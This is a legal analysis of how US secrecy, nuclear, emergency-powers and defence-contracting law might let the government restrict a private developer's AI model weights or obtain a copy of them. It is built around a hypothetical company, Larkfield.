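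A court could reasonably decide either way on published weights. The phrase "any information" is very broad, but Congress was trying to protect the exchange of ideas. Larkfield would have a better argument against an order cutting off its customers in Europe, because the model sends them text, which is an ordinary kind of informational material. The government could answer that the model writes each reply on request, so the text does not exist when the customer signs up.

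The exemption would not help Larkfield resist an order to give the Pentagon a copy, because it covers imports and exports, and moving a file between American data centres is neither. Larkfield would have to rely on the lack of a foreign interest in its weights.

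## Secrecy orders and classification

The government can use secrecy law even when no foreign party has an interest in the weights. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, it can forbid an American company to disclose an invention the company funded itself. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes nuclear weapons data secret from the moment anyone creates it. Officials can also classify information, though mostly the government's own. All three powers restrict who may learn something, so they are better suited to stopping a company from sharing its weights than to making it hand over a copy.

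### How an inventor receives a secrecy order

A patent application must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) traces the first secrecy orders to fears during the First World War about what such descriptions would reveal. Congress allowed the orders again in the Second World War and extended them to peacetime in 1951.

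Staff at the Patent Office screen new applications against a list of sensitive technologies. The current list is classified, but the 1971 version included inflatable boats and solar generators as well as chemical weapons. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Application in Foreign Country* requires the Commissioner of Patents to let the defence agencies inspect an application for a private invention if he thinks publishing it might harm national security. If the head of one of those agencies concludes that disclosure would be detrimental, the commissioner must order secrecy and withhold the patent. When the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency head only has to think that publication might do harm.

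A secrecy order lasts a year, and the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency determines that the national interest still requires it. Orders in force during a declared national emergency last until six months after the emergency ends. Dozens of emergencies are in force today, so a literal reading of that rule would make renewal unnecessary, but the Patent Office still describes orders as lasting one year at a time.

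Secrecy orders vary in severity, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025). The mildest type mainly prevents unlawful exports and lets the inventor use the technical data widely. A stricter type requires the inventor to handle classified data in the application like any other classified material. A general order covers the remaining cases, including those from agencies outside the Defense Department.

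An inventor can petition for permission to disclose the invention or to have the order rescinded, but the Patent Office sends the petition to the relevant defence agency for a decision. If the petition is denied, the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Patent Office expects about five petitions a year to rescind an order.

Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knows of a secrecy order and wilfully discloses the invention, or material information about it, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The commissioner can also treat the invention as abandoned, in which case the applicant loses the patent and every claim against the government based on the invention.

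The government owes compensation for the damage an order causes and for any government use of the invention. An applicant can file a claim once the Patent Office confirms that it would have allowed the patent without the order. If the applicant and the agency cannot settle, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers just, and the U.S. Code lets the applicant sue for the rest. These claims are hard to win because few inventors can prove what they would have earned from a product they could not sell. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who invented a defence for aircraft against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in 2014. They settled for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

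At the end of September 2024, the latest date with an official count, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the Patent Office's figures, shows 356 new orders in fiscal 2024, up from 45 in 2020. None of the 356 were imposed on private inventors, compared with 25 the year before. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, gives a total of 6,543 for fiscal 2025, with 18 new orders on private inventors, but cites no source.

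### Why the Act rarely reaches weights

The Act applies only to inventions described in a patent application. If Larkfield never files one, the commissioner has nothing to show the defence agencies and no power to issue an order. Larkfield can protect its weights as trade secrets, which need no registration. It could even publish them. In 1979 the director of the National Security Agency said of one inventor that there would have been "no question of a secrecy order" if he had published in academic journals instead.

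Even if Larkfield applied for a patent, it would not need to include the weights. It could satisfy the disclosure rule by describing the model's structure and how to train it, since a skilled team with enough chips could then build its own version. Larkfield also could not easily patent the weights themselves, because a federal appeals court held in *Digitech v. Electronics for Imaging* (2014) that a collection of data, as such, is not patentable. Officials who inspected the application might learn how Larkfield trains its models but would not get a model they could run.

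A secrecy order also does not transfer custody. The government may use the invention, since the Act provides compensation for that use, but it would have to build its own version from the description. The Act does not require the inventor to hand over a prototype, and Larkfield could keep running its model while the order was in effect.

A secrecy order could still matter if Larkfield had applied to patent a new architecture, the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into. People who download weights need to know the architecture to run them, so Larkfield could not openly release the weights of any model with that architecture without disclosing the invention, which the order would prohibit. Larkfield could probably keep selling access to the model, because customers see its answers and not its structure.

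A secrecy order on a training method would do less to stop a release of the weights. Finished weights reveal little about how a developer produced them, so Larkfield could argue that publishing them disclosed nothing material. The order would disrupt work inside the company more. Depending on the type of order, Larkfield might need permission before explaining the method to a research partner or a foreign engineer.

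A secrecy order could also come too late. American patent law lets inventors publish their work up to a year before they apply for a patent, and an order cannot undo that publication. Nestor argues that a 2011 reform made the Act less effective by widening the exceptions that allow this. The problem is particularly relevant to AI inventions because AI researchers often publish quickly.

Larkfield might object that an order violates the First Amendment by silencing it in advance. In the *Pentagon Papers* case (1971), the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War, and said that there is a heavy presumption against any such prior restraint. Nestor suggests that it should be even harder for the government to silence a private inventor, whose information the government never owned. But a court might worry more about instructions for a weapon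 than about political history, and Nestor accepts that some inventions would be dangerous enough to justify an order.

Inventors have struggled to get a ruling on whether secrecy orders violate their right to free speech. The judge in the Damnjanovics' case dismissed their free-speech claim because the Air Force had already lifted the secrecy order. If they had sued earlier, the government could have tried to end the case by arguing that litigation would expose state secrets.

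### Classifying a privately built model

*AI “Born Secret”?*, by Zhang and Henderson, explains that most information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that someone else produces for it. Larkfield trained its model with its own money for ordinary customers, so officials could not classify the weights under this order, however dangerous they thought the model was.

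A president could rewrite the order to remove that limit, but this alone would not bind Larkfield. Officials and contractors have to protect classified information largely because they agreed to when they took a job, a clearance or a contract. The espionage laws also apply to outsiders, but courts have generally read them to protect information the government itself holds closely.

A defence contract can make a model eligible for classification. If the Pentagon pays Larkfield to build a separate model for military planning, officials can classify that model because Larkfield produced it for the government. They could also classify a version that Larkfield had trained on secret documents, because someone with the weights might extract passages the model memorised. A contract to use the ordinary commercial model would not let officials classify it unless the contract also gave the government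 ownership of the weights or control over who could see them.

Classifying the military version would not classify the commercial model Larkfield built it from. But Larkfield would have to keep the military version on approved systems and let only cleared staff work on it. Contractors must usually return or destroy classified material at the end of a contract unless the agency lets them keep it. The government could therefore end up with the only copy of the military version, which would probably contain most of what made the commercial model valuable. Before it signs the contract, Larkfield can reduce this risk by arranging to keep classified material out of training and have the model look up documents when it needs them.

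Congress could let agencies classify AI research done outside government. Mark and Scher consider such a scheme, with the Atomic Energy Act as its precedent. They expect courts to treat it as a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by proving a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Such a threat would be difficult to prove for research whose dangers depend on what somebody later builds with it. The scheme also covers scientific findings, which courts are more likely to protect as speech than they are to protect a file of weights.

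### The born-secret rule and the *Progressive* case

The Atomic Energy Act is the main exception to the rule that officials must act before information becomes secret. It defines restricted data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, or the use of that material to produce energy. Such data is "born secret", meaning it is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher works it out without seeing a classified document. It stays restricted until the government declassifies it.

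Anyone who communicates restricted data with intent to injure the United States can be sentenced to life in prison, and anyone who does so with only reason to believe that the data will be used to injure it can be sentenced to up to ten years. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop anyone who is about to break the law.

The government used that last power in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and collected public information for a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government conceded that much of the material was public, but said that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together. Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against the magazine. He distinguished the *Pentagon Papers* case partly because a statute authorised this kind of injunction.

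The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. *Progressive* is therefore a single trial judge's preliminary decision, and no other court has to follow it. But it shows that a judge may accept the born-secret rule when the government can describe a specific and very serious danger.

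### Whether the rule covers a model

Zhang and Henderson argue that a developer may be communicating restricted data if its model gives a user instructions for building a nuclear weapon, even if the model assembled them from public sources. This follows fairly directly from *Progressive*. The government would still have to show that the answer contained information it had not declassified, so a developer would break no law if its model repeated an encyclopaedia's account of the first atomic bombs.

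They also suggest that the weights could be born secret if the public can extract nuclear data from them. If a model stays on the developer's servers behind effective filters, they think perhaps only its outputs would be restricted.

The argument that weights are restricted data is strongest for a model that has memorised a secret document, because the file then contains the data in an unusual format, much as an encrypted copy would. The argument is weaker for a model that can work out a weapon design when asked, because the design may not exist in the file beforehand. The Act restricts data, not the ability to produce it. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. The government classified his paper, but his ability to write another did not make him restricted data.

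The distinction based on filters is also hard to find in the Act. A filter does not change what the weights contain, but it does affect whether the developer communicates anything, which is what the criminal provision punishes. On that basis, a court could let Larkfield sell filtered access but forbid it to publish the weights, without deciding whether the file itself is secret.

A court would have practical reasons to avoid declaring a whole model restricted data. Nobody can reliably pick out the weights that hold nuclear knowledge, so the label would cover billions of weights that the model also uses for ordinary tasks such as writing emails and translating French. Larkfield might not know that its model contained restricted data, because checking the model's answers requires classified information that its staff do not have.

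The government would also have to prove what Larkfield had reason to believe. In *Progressive*, Warren seems to have inferred this from the danger of the article. Zhang and Henderson think that developers' public warnings about nuclear and other risks could serve as evidence. But general warnings seem like weak evidence that a particular release will communicate particular data. An internal test in which the model produced a workable design would be much stronger evidence. Unfortunately, this gives developers a reason not to run such tests.

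### What the government could do with the model

If the rule did apply, the most useful power would be an injunction. A court could forbid Larkfield to publish the weights, send them to anyone else or offer the model without a nuclear filter. The government might win an injunction more easily than it did against the magazine if, as Mark and Scher expect, courts do not treat weights as protected speech.

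Zhang and Henderson add that the Energy Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer to evaluate a suspect model's outputs. Larkfield could respond as it would to a grand jury subpoena, by offering to run the tests itself.

The rule does not transfer ownership of restricted data to the government or expressly require a private holder to surrender it. Officials could still press Larkfield to delete the weights or move them to a secure government site. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe in *Scientific American*. The magazine cut the disputed passages and let officials destroy 3,000 printed copies. Because it complied, no court decided whether it was legally required to.

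Unlike the magazine's printers, Larkfield could retrain the model to remove the nuclear knowledge and then ask the court to lift the injunction, although the government would want proof that nobody could restore that knowledge with a little more training. The rule covers only nuclear data, so it would not help a president who wanted to restrict a model because it could break into computer networks or design a virus.

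## How courts read broad statutes: major questions and Loper Bright

None of the statutes covered so far mentions model weights, so the government has to persuade a judge that a general phrase, such as the DPA's power to "allocate" materials and services, covers an order for them. Two recent lines of Supreme Court decisions make that harder. Under the major questions doctrine, judges look for clear authority from Congress before they accept that a general phrase grants a power of vast economic or political significance. Under *Loper Bright* (2024), judges decide for themselves what the phrase means, even if an agency's reading is reasonable.

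### What makes a question major

The leading case on the major questions doctrine is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency set limits on power-plant emissions based on the "best system of emission reduction". In 2015 the agency relied on those words for a plan to move electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. The Supreme Court ruled, six to three, that Congress had not given the agency that power. The Court had reasoned this way before, but the Congressional Research Service (2022) notes that it had never used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion.

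*West Virginia v. EPA*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes both parts of the major questions test. A judge first considers the history and breadth of the power officials claim, and its economic and political significance. In an extraordinary case, officials must then point to "clear congressional authorization", and a merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough.

The Court has not set a dollar amount at which a question becomes major, and the law firm Venable (2026) lists this as unresolved. In past cases, the emissions plan involved billions of dollars in compliance costs, and President Biden's attempt to cancel student loans, which the Court stopped in 2023, involved $430 billion.

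### The eviction ban

During the covid pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) barred landlords in most of the country from evicting tenants who could not pay rent. It relied on a 1944 law that authorises whatever regulations an official judges necessary to stop disease spreading between states. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court let a ruling against the ban take effect.

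The 1944 law also lists measures such as fumigation, pest extermination and the destruction of infected animals, and ends with "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary". The majority took the list to mean that Congress had in mind action aimed directly at a disease. An eviction ban worked only indirectly, by keeping people from moving. Officials had generally used the law for quarantines and for bans on selling animals, such as small turtles that carry salmonella. The majority also worried that the CDC's reading would allow other measures, such as making manufacturers give free computers to people working from home.

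A developer would quote the majority's statements that Congress must use "exceedingly clear language" to significantly alter the government's power over private property, and that the right to exclude others is one of the most fundamental parts of ownership. A developer that has to hand over a copy of its weights loses that right, even if it keeps its own copy.

Justice Breyer and two colleagues dissented. He thought the list added to the CDC's powers, and pointed out that the law plainly allowed quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than an eviction ban does. He also objected that the Court was acting on an emergency application, without full briefing or argument. But the majority's method matters for the DPA because the Court limited an official's choice of measures even though Congress had left that choice to his judgment.

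### The tariff case

On 20 February 2026, four days before Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic, the Court decided *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and had used IEEPA to tax imports from almost every country. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026), the government collected more than $200 billion.

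Six justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The statute lets the president "regulate" imports, but the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. When Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and sets limits on the rate, the duration or the procedure. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs in the nearly 50 years since Congress passed it.

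The justices divided over whether they needed the major questions doctrine to reach this result.

| Justices | IEEPA tariffs | Major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Unlawful | Applies, including to emergency statutes |
| Gorsuch | Unlawful | Applies, as a rule that protects Congress's lawmaking power |
| Barrett | Unlawful | Applies, as part of reading words in context |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Unlawful | Unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer |
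| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Lawful | Satisfied, and should not apply to foreign affairs |

Only three justices relied on the doctrine, so that part of the opinion is not binding precedent, as the law firm Dorsey & Whitney points out, and even they disagreed about how to apply it. Gorsuch would always require a clear statement from Congress, partly because a president can veto any attempt to take a power back. Barrett would not abandon a statute's most natural reading to satisfy such a rule, and she accepts less obvious evidence that Congress meant to grant a power. The government might therefore find her easier to persuade in a DPA case.

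The Regulatory Review concludes that the major questions doctrine "appears more tenuous" after the decision. That seems right if the doctrine is a separate rule. But Justice Kagan, who rejects the doctrine, relied on much of the same evidence as Chief Justice Roberts, including past practice and how Congress usually delegates a power. A developer could present that evidence to all six justices without mentioning the doctrine.

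The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency laws, because Congress writes them broadly to cover events it cannot foresee. Judge Taranto and three colleagues on the appeals court had been sympathetic. The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling* quotes Taranto's view that IEEPA was an "eyes-open" grant of broad emergency authority. Roberts replied that the Court had already rejected the government's argument in the student-loan case, and he quoted Justice Jackson's warning in the steel seizure case that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".

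Kavanaugh's dissent, as Roberts and Gorsuch describe it, proposed a foreign affairs exception that would apply when a president uses a statute to influence allies or enemies, even if his order has significant effects at home. Thomas argued separately that Congress may delegate most of its powers without limit, but not the power to make rules for depriving people of life, liberty or property. He regarded importing as a privilege, so the tariffs passed his test. A company's weights are its property, so his theory would help the government less in a dispute over their custody.

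The decision also weakens the case for using IEEPA to obtain weights. The statute's text would support the government more than it did for tariffs, because it expressly lets the president compel a transfer. But the majority described IEEPA's powers as ways to sanction foreigners or control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and an order to move Larkfield's weights to the Pentagon would do neither. The majority also called *Dames & Moore*, the government's main precedent for compelled transfers, "exceedingly narrow".

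### *Loper Bright* and the president's judgment

From 1984 to 2024, judges generally accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended this practice, known as *Chevron* deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), which requires judges to find the best reading themselves.

Loper Bright takes away an advantage the government might have had in a case about weights, because judges do not have to accept an agency's reading of a statute, such as FEMA's view that the DPA covers products a company does not already sell. They may still find such a reading persuasive, especially if officials have held it consistently for a long time.

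Congress can still give officials discretion. The Court recognised in *Loper Bright* that this may be the best reading of a statute, and gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that can grant discretion. The judge then has to decide where that discretion ends.

The DPA's allocation power lets the president set the manner, conditions and extent of an allocation "as he shall deem necessary or appropriate". Courts have sometimes treated decisions made under such wording as nearly unreviewable. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court held that judges could not review a CIA director's decision to dismiss an employee under a statute that allowed dismissal whenever he should "deem" it necessary or advisable, although they could still hear constitutional claims.

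*Learning Resources* gives the government a further argument, because the DPA contains the kind of sweeping language that the majority found missing from IEEPA. The majority contrasted IEEPA with a 1962 trade law that lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports.

Yet the CDC relied on very similar statutory language in the eviction case and lost. The two decisions are consistent if such language lets an official choose how far to use a power but does not grant a different power. The 1962 law mentions duties, so charging fees was a natural way to adjust imports, whereas an eviction ban was unlike any measure listed in the CDC's statute.

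If that is right, the president decides whether the armed forces need Larkfield's model, how much of its capacity they receive and on what terms, while a judge decides whether weights are a material or a service and whether an order to hand them over is an allocation. H.R. 7688, the pending DPA bill, would not change who decides these questions.

### The government's replies

The government can argue that the DPA differs from the laws in these cases. The EPA and the CDC claimed sweeping powers under laws about pollution and disease. Congress wrote Title I of the DPA to let presidents direct private companies, and it renewed the Act in September 2026, months after Hegseth's threat to Anthropic.

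Rozenshtein accepts that Congress clearly authorised some kinds of compulsion in the DPA, but he thinks the government's position weakens as a demand moves away from priority access to existing products. The tariff case supports him, because the Court rejected the tariffs even though IEEPA expressly grants powers to compel and prohibit. The DPA's renewal is also weak evidence of what Congress thought the Act allowed, since it was a new expiry date in a stopgap spending law. Congress had gone further with the eviction ban by extending it for a month itself, and the majority still held that the CDC lacked the power to impose it.

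A second reply is that the major questions doctrine does not cover national security. Justice Kavanaugh argued this in a solo concurrence in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). He wrote that the Court had not applied the doctrine to national security or foreign policy, because Congress usually means to give presidents "substantial authority and flexibility" there. This reasonably describes how Congress often legislates about threats it cannot predict. But the case concerned subsidies for telephone and internet service, so the Court did not have to decide the point.

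In the tariff case, two other justices joined Kavanaugh in supporting an exception. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett refused to apply one to tariffs, which the Constitution entrusts to Congress alone in peacetime, but left open whether one might apply to other powers. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson did not need to address the question. No majority has therefore accepted or rejected the exception.

Gorsuch accepted that the doctrine may have less force where Congress and the president share power, such as Congress's power to raise armies and the president's power to command them. Government lawyers would argue that supplying the armed forces is also a shared power. Larkfield would answer that the power to command an army does not include taking a company's property at home, as the Court held in the steel seizure case. The government's argument would be stronger if troops already depended on the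 model than if officials only wanted to keep it out of private hands.

The last reply is that the major questions doctrine does not apply to presidents because they are not agencies. The Court stated the doctrine in 2021 and 2022 as a rule about what Congress lets "an agency" do, and presidents, unlike agency staff, answer to voters. A federal appeals court accepted this distinction in 2023 when it upheld President Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors, but other appeals courts disagreed, and the 2023 ruling was later vacated.

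The distinction between the president and agencies now looks weak. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied the major questions doctrine to a president, and Gorsuch reports that the three dissenters also accepted that Trump needed clear authorisation. The government could similarly argue that *Loper Bright* does not apply to the president, because it interpreted a law on judicial review of agencies that does not cover him. But the justices did not defer to Trump's reading of IEEPA, and an allocation order for weights would probably come from the Commerce Department, which is an agency.

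### A copy and exclusive custody

Suppose Commerce orders Larkfield to give the Pentagon one copy of its weights. Gorsuch thought he and the dissenters largely agreed on four clues to whether Congress has clearly granted a power:

- whether officials are putting an old law to a new use
- how the executive has read the law in the past
- whether the action matches the official's expertise
- whether the wording is oblique or merely general

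The government is not known to have used the Defense Production Act (DPA) to obtain a model's weights, which favours Larkfield. Past readings of the Act by FEMA and Homeland Security help the government a little, as does the Pentagon's expertise, since it regularly buys military technology. The power to set "conditions" is about as general as a power to "regulate".

The government could also argue that the question is not major because the order would affect one company, which could go on selling its model. Larkfield would ask the judge to consider the whole power the government was claiming, not just this order. That power would also reach other companies' source code. The Supreme Court took the same approach to the CDC's eviction moratorium when it asked whether the agency's reading of its power would let it require manufacturers to provide free computers.

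A court could reasonably accept either argument. If it found the question major, the order would probably fail, because its basis in the text is only arguable. Otherwise, the court would look for the best reading of the DPA under *Loper Bright*, and the result would depend on the ordinary arguments about rated orders and allocations.

An order for exclusive custody would be much more novel than a demand for a copy. Title I already lets the government make companies sell things, so a demand for a copy at least resembles a compelled sale, but making Larkfield erase its own copies does not resemble selling or allocating a supply. The order would also be far larger in scale, because it would close the business and cut off every customer. The same theory would let a president take over the whole frontier AI industry one company at a time.

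The limits Congress has put on seizures make the order even harder to defend. If "allocate" included exclusive custody, the president could ignore the limits that section 18 of the Selective Service Act puts on seizing a plant. Kagan made the same kind of argument about tariffs, writing that the government's reading of IEEPA would let any president escape the limits in the tariff laws. Her argument did not rely on the major questions doctrine, so Larkfield could use it even with judges who reject the doctrine.

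The national-security reply is also weaker here, because a copy of the model would be enough for the armed forces. The government would have to explain why defence also requires Larkfield to lose its own copy, and it would probably say that the model is too dangerous for a private company to hold. That would turn an order for military supplies into a way of regulating dangerous AI. Mark and Scher think agencies need new legislation for such regulation, partly because of the major questions doctrine, though they allow that emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency.

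## Data rights in defence contracts

If a developer had already promised its weights in a contract, the government could seek them under that contract without relying on a broad reading of an old statute. Defence contracts often give the Pentagon rights in software, with default terms set by its procurement rules, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS). The defaults depend mainly on who paid to develop the software and whether the company also sells it to the public. A developer can therefore give the government rights in a model unintentionally, particularly if it adapts the model with government money.

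### Who paid, and what the licence allows

A contract that requires a company to deliver non-commercial software normally includes the clause *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025). The clause gives the government one of three standard licences, and the company keeps ownership under all of them.

| Who paid for development | Licence | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
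| Government alone | Unlimited rights | Use, change, copy or publish the software for any purpose, and let others do so |
| Both | Government-purpose rights | Use it freely inside the government, and let outsiders use it for government work but not commercially |
| Company alone | Restricted rights | Run it on one computer at a time, back it up and modify it, and share it with contractors in a few cases |

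Government-purpose rights normally last five years from the date of the contract. After that the government has unlimited rights and can let other companies use the software commercially.

Restricted rights would protect a model developer less than the name suggests. They let the government use the software on only one computer at a time, which is a tight limit for a model that runs on many chips. But the government may also modify the software, and the definition does not limit what the government may use it for. The clause also stops the parties from agreeing to give the government lesser rights. If the clause covered Larkfield's weights, the Pentagon could argue that a contractual ban on mass surveillance was invalid because it gave the government less than restricted rights.

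The DFARS subpart *Computer Software, Computer Software Documentation, and Associated Rights* sets a different rule for commercial software. Officials must normally buy it under the licence the seller offers the public, and the government gets only the rights in that licence. Officials who want more rights must negotiate for them and may not require the seller to agree.

The Pentagon could argue that Larkfield's model is not commercial software, even though Larkfield has paying customers. The DFARS definition covers software that a company has sold, leased or licensed to the public, or offered to the public in any of those ways, and on this argument Larkfield has only ever sold a service. Larkfield would rather treat the weights as part of a commercial product, but against a DPA order it would stress that it has never supplied them to anyone. It could reconcile the two positions by saying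 that customers pay to use software that includes the weights, on terms that don't give them a copy.

### Software, database or technical data

The DFARS definitions do not mention model weights. The National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) warns that the categories of software and technical data fit weights badly, and sometimes not at all.

A "computer program" is a set of instructions, rules or routines that can cause a computer to perform an operation. Weights alone do not do this, because separate code has to load them and carry out the multiplications. But "computer software" is a wider term that includes algorithms, formulae and "related material that would enable the software to be reproduced", and nobody could reproduce Larkfield's model without its weights.

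A "computer database" is a collection of recorded data that a computer can process. Taken literally, that definition covers model weights, which are a file of numbers. The definitions of software and database exclude each other, so weights cannot be both. Software is probably the better label, because people consult a database for its information, whereas a computer uses weights to work out its next step. Still, a court could reasonably prefer the literal reading.

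If weights are a database, they may also be technical data, which *Small Business Boot Camp* (2026), a briefing for defence contractors, defines as recorded information of a scientific or technical nature. *How Gov't AI Protections May Affect Contractors' Data Rights* (Evans and Conroy, 2024) points out that some databases contain no such information. Those databases may be neither technical data nor computer software, which would leave the Pentagon with no default rights in them. Larkfield could argue that its weights are such a database, but a file computed by a machine-learning process seems technical.

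Larkfield would much prefer its weights to be classed as commercial software rather than technical data, because its own licence would then determine what the government may do with them. For commercial technical data, the DFARS gives the government some rights by default, including unlimited rights in data necessary for "operation, maintenance, installation, or training". (Training here means teaching people to use the product.) According to Evans and Conroy, the Pentagon has historically read that phrase extremely broadly and might use it to override commercial licences for datasets. A model cannot operate without its weights, so a contracting officer could argue that the phrase covers them too.

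### Rights in a file the government never receives

A licence sets out what the government may do with a file, but does not by itself oblige anyone to deliver it. The government's unlimited rights in software it paid for do not depend on delivery. The Pentagon could therefore have the right to copy and publish a program that exists only on a contractor's servers, but still need a separate contract term to obtain it.

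The DFARS requires officials to specify in each contract which software the company must deliver and when. Two clauses from 1988 let them postpone that decision. Under one of them, *Deferred Delivery of Technical Data or Computer Software*, the contract names certain items, and officials can require their delivery until two years after the work ends.

*Deferred Ordering of Technical Data or Computer Software* (1988) goes further because the contract does not have to name the data or software to be delivered. The government can order any technical data or software "generated in the performance of this contract" during the work and for three years afterwards. It pays only for converting, copying and delivering the file, so Larkfield could not charge the very large price it might demand under a rated order.

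The word "generated" limits what officials can order. The DFARS defines it as first created in the performance of the contract, which excludes weights that Larkfield trained before the contract. The definition should also exclude a new commercial model that Larkfield trained with its own money while the contract was running. Officials could order weights that Larkfield produced as part of the contracted work, if those weights are software or technical data.

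The DFARS suggests several alternatives to delivering source code, including subscriptions, access agreements and escrow. Under an escrow agreement, a third party would hold a copy of Larkfield's weights and release it to the Pentagon if an agreed event occurred, such as Larkfield's bankruptcy or its refusal to continue the service. A developer that accepted escrow would consent in advance to a transfer that the government might not otherwise be able to compel.

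### Prototype agreements

These defaults apply to ordinary procurement contracts. The Pentagon can also buy technology through "other transactions", which Congress exempted from most procurement law to attract companies that would not accept the standard terms. Under one kind, the prototype agreement, the Pentagon pays a company to develop and test something for military use. The DFARS data clauses apply only if the parties include them, so the two sides have to negotiate the licence, any delivery and any limits on use.

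The Defense Department made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The department announced OpenAI's award as a prototype other transaction agreement, and Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype agreement. Google and xAI announced theirs as contracts, but companies also use that word loosely for prototype agreements, so the legal form of those two awards is less certain.

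For at least OpenAI and Anthropic, the DFARS does not settle whether the government has any claim to the weights. To find out, outsiders would need to read the agreements, which the parties do not normally publish. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept, a news site, had to sue for records of the four companies' defence work.

Negotiated terms can be better or worse for a developer than the defaults. If the Pentagon badly wants a company's model, the company can refuse any delivery and keep its limits on use, while a company eager for classified work might accept terms that no regulation would have imposed.

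### Three versions of Larkfield's contract

Suppose first that Larkfield trained its model entirely with its investors' money and sells the Pentagon the same service it sells everyone else, under an ordinary procurement contract. If the model is commercial software, the Pentagon gets only the use of it. If a court decided that the weights were noncommercial, restricted rights would apply only to software that Larkfield had to deliver or otherwise provided, and it has provided none. A deferred-ordering clause would not help the Pentagon either, because Larkfield did not generate the weights under the contract. The Pentagon would have no contractual basis for demanding a copy and would have to rely on a statute.

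The second version is much riskier for Larkfield. The Pentagon pays it to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, in this case military logistics records. Engineers can do this in two main ways. They can adjust all of the model's weights slightly, which produces a new file as large as the original, or they can leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, which often takes up less than 1 per cent as much space.

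The choice between an adapter and a completely new file could determine what the government has rights in, because the DFARS funding test applies to the "lowest practicable segregable portion" of the software. An adapter is easy to separate from the original weights, so the Pentagon, which paid for all of the adapter, would have unlimited rights in it, while Larkfield kept full control of the original weights. With a completely new file, the Pentagon could argue that private and public money had funded a single item, and claim government-purpose rights in all of it.

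Larkfield could reply that subtracting the original weights from the tuned ones shows exactly what the public money changed. That is a reasonable argument about funding, but the differences are useless without the original weights, so a court might not regard them as a separate portion of the software. Evans and Conroy note that contractors generally have to prove they paid for their software, and that a company may lack the records to show how little a neural network changed during training. The government may even claim that tuned weights were developed under the contract if the base model was entirely commercial, and according to The National Law Review, the regulations give no clear answer.

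Larkfield's best defence may be that the tuned model is still commercial. Software stays commercial if it needs only minor modification, including changes of a kind that companies customarily make for commercial customers. Many developers sell fine-tuning to businesses. The argument is weaker if the Pentagon wants something that no business can buy. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes documents that reveal a request for technology that refuses fewer commands, although the contract language is disputed. Training a model to accept military requests that its developer normally blocks might not count as a minor modification.

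If Larkfield lost that argument and its contract contained a deferred-ordering clause, the Pentagon could obtain the tuned weights for the cost of copying them. With government-purpose rights, it could also give them to one of Larkfield's competitors for government work, provided the competitor accepted limits on use and disclosure. This is the most direct contractual route to a copy of a frontier model, but Larkfield can block it before signing by refusing the clause, insisting on commercial terms or agreeing to supply only an adapter, which doesn't work without the original model.

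In the third version, Larkfield has installed a copy of its weights on a classified government network with no outside connection. The Pentagon controls the building and the machines. If its administrators also have the encryption keys, they could copy the file, but whether they are allowed to depends on the licence. Under the DFARS, use, modification, reproduction and release are separate rights, so a licence to use the model on one network does not by itself permit the Pentagon to retrain it or copy it to another network. When the licence expires, the Pentagon loses the right to use the model, but the file may still be on the servers, and Larkfield's staff cannot check without clearance.

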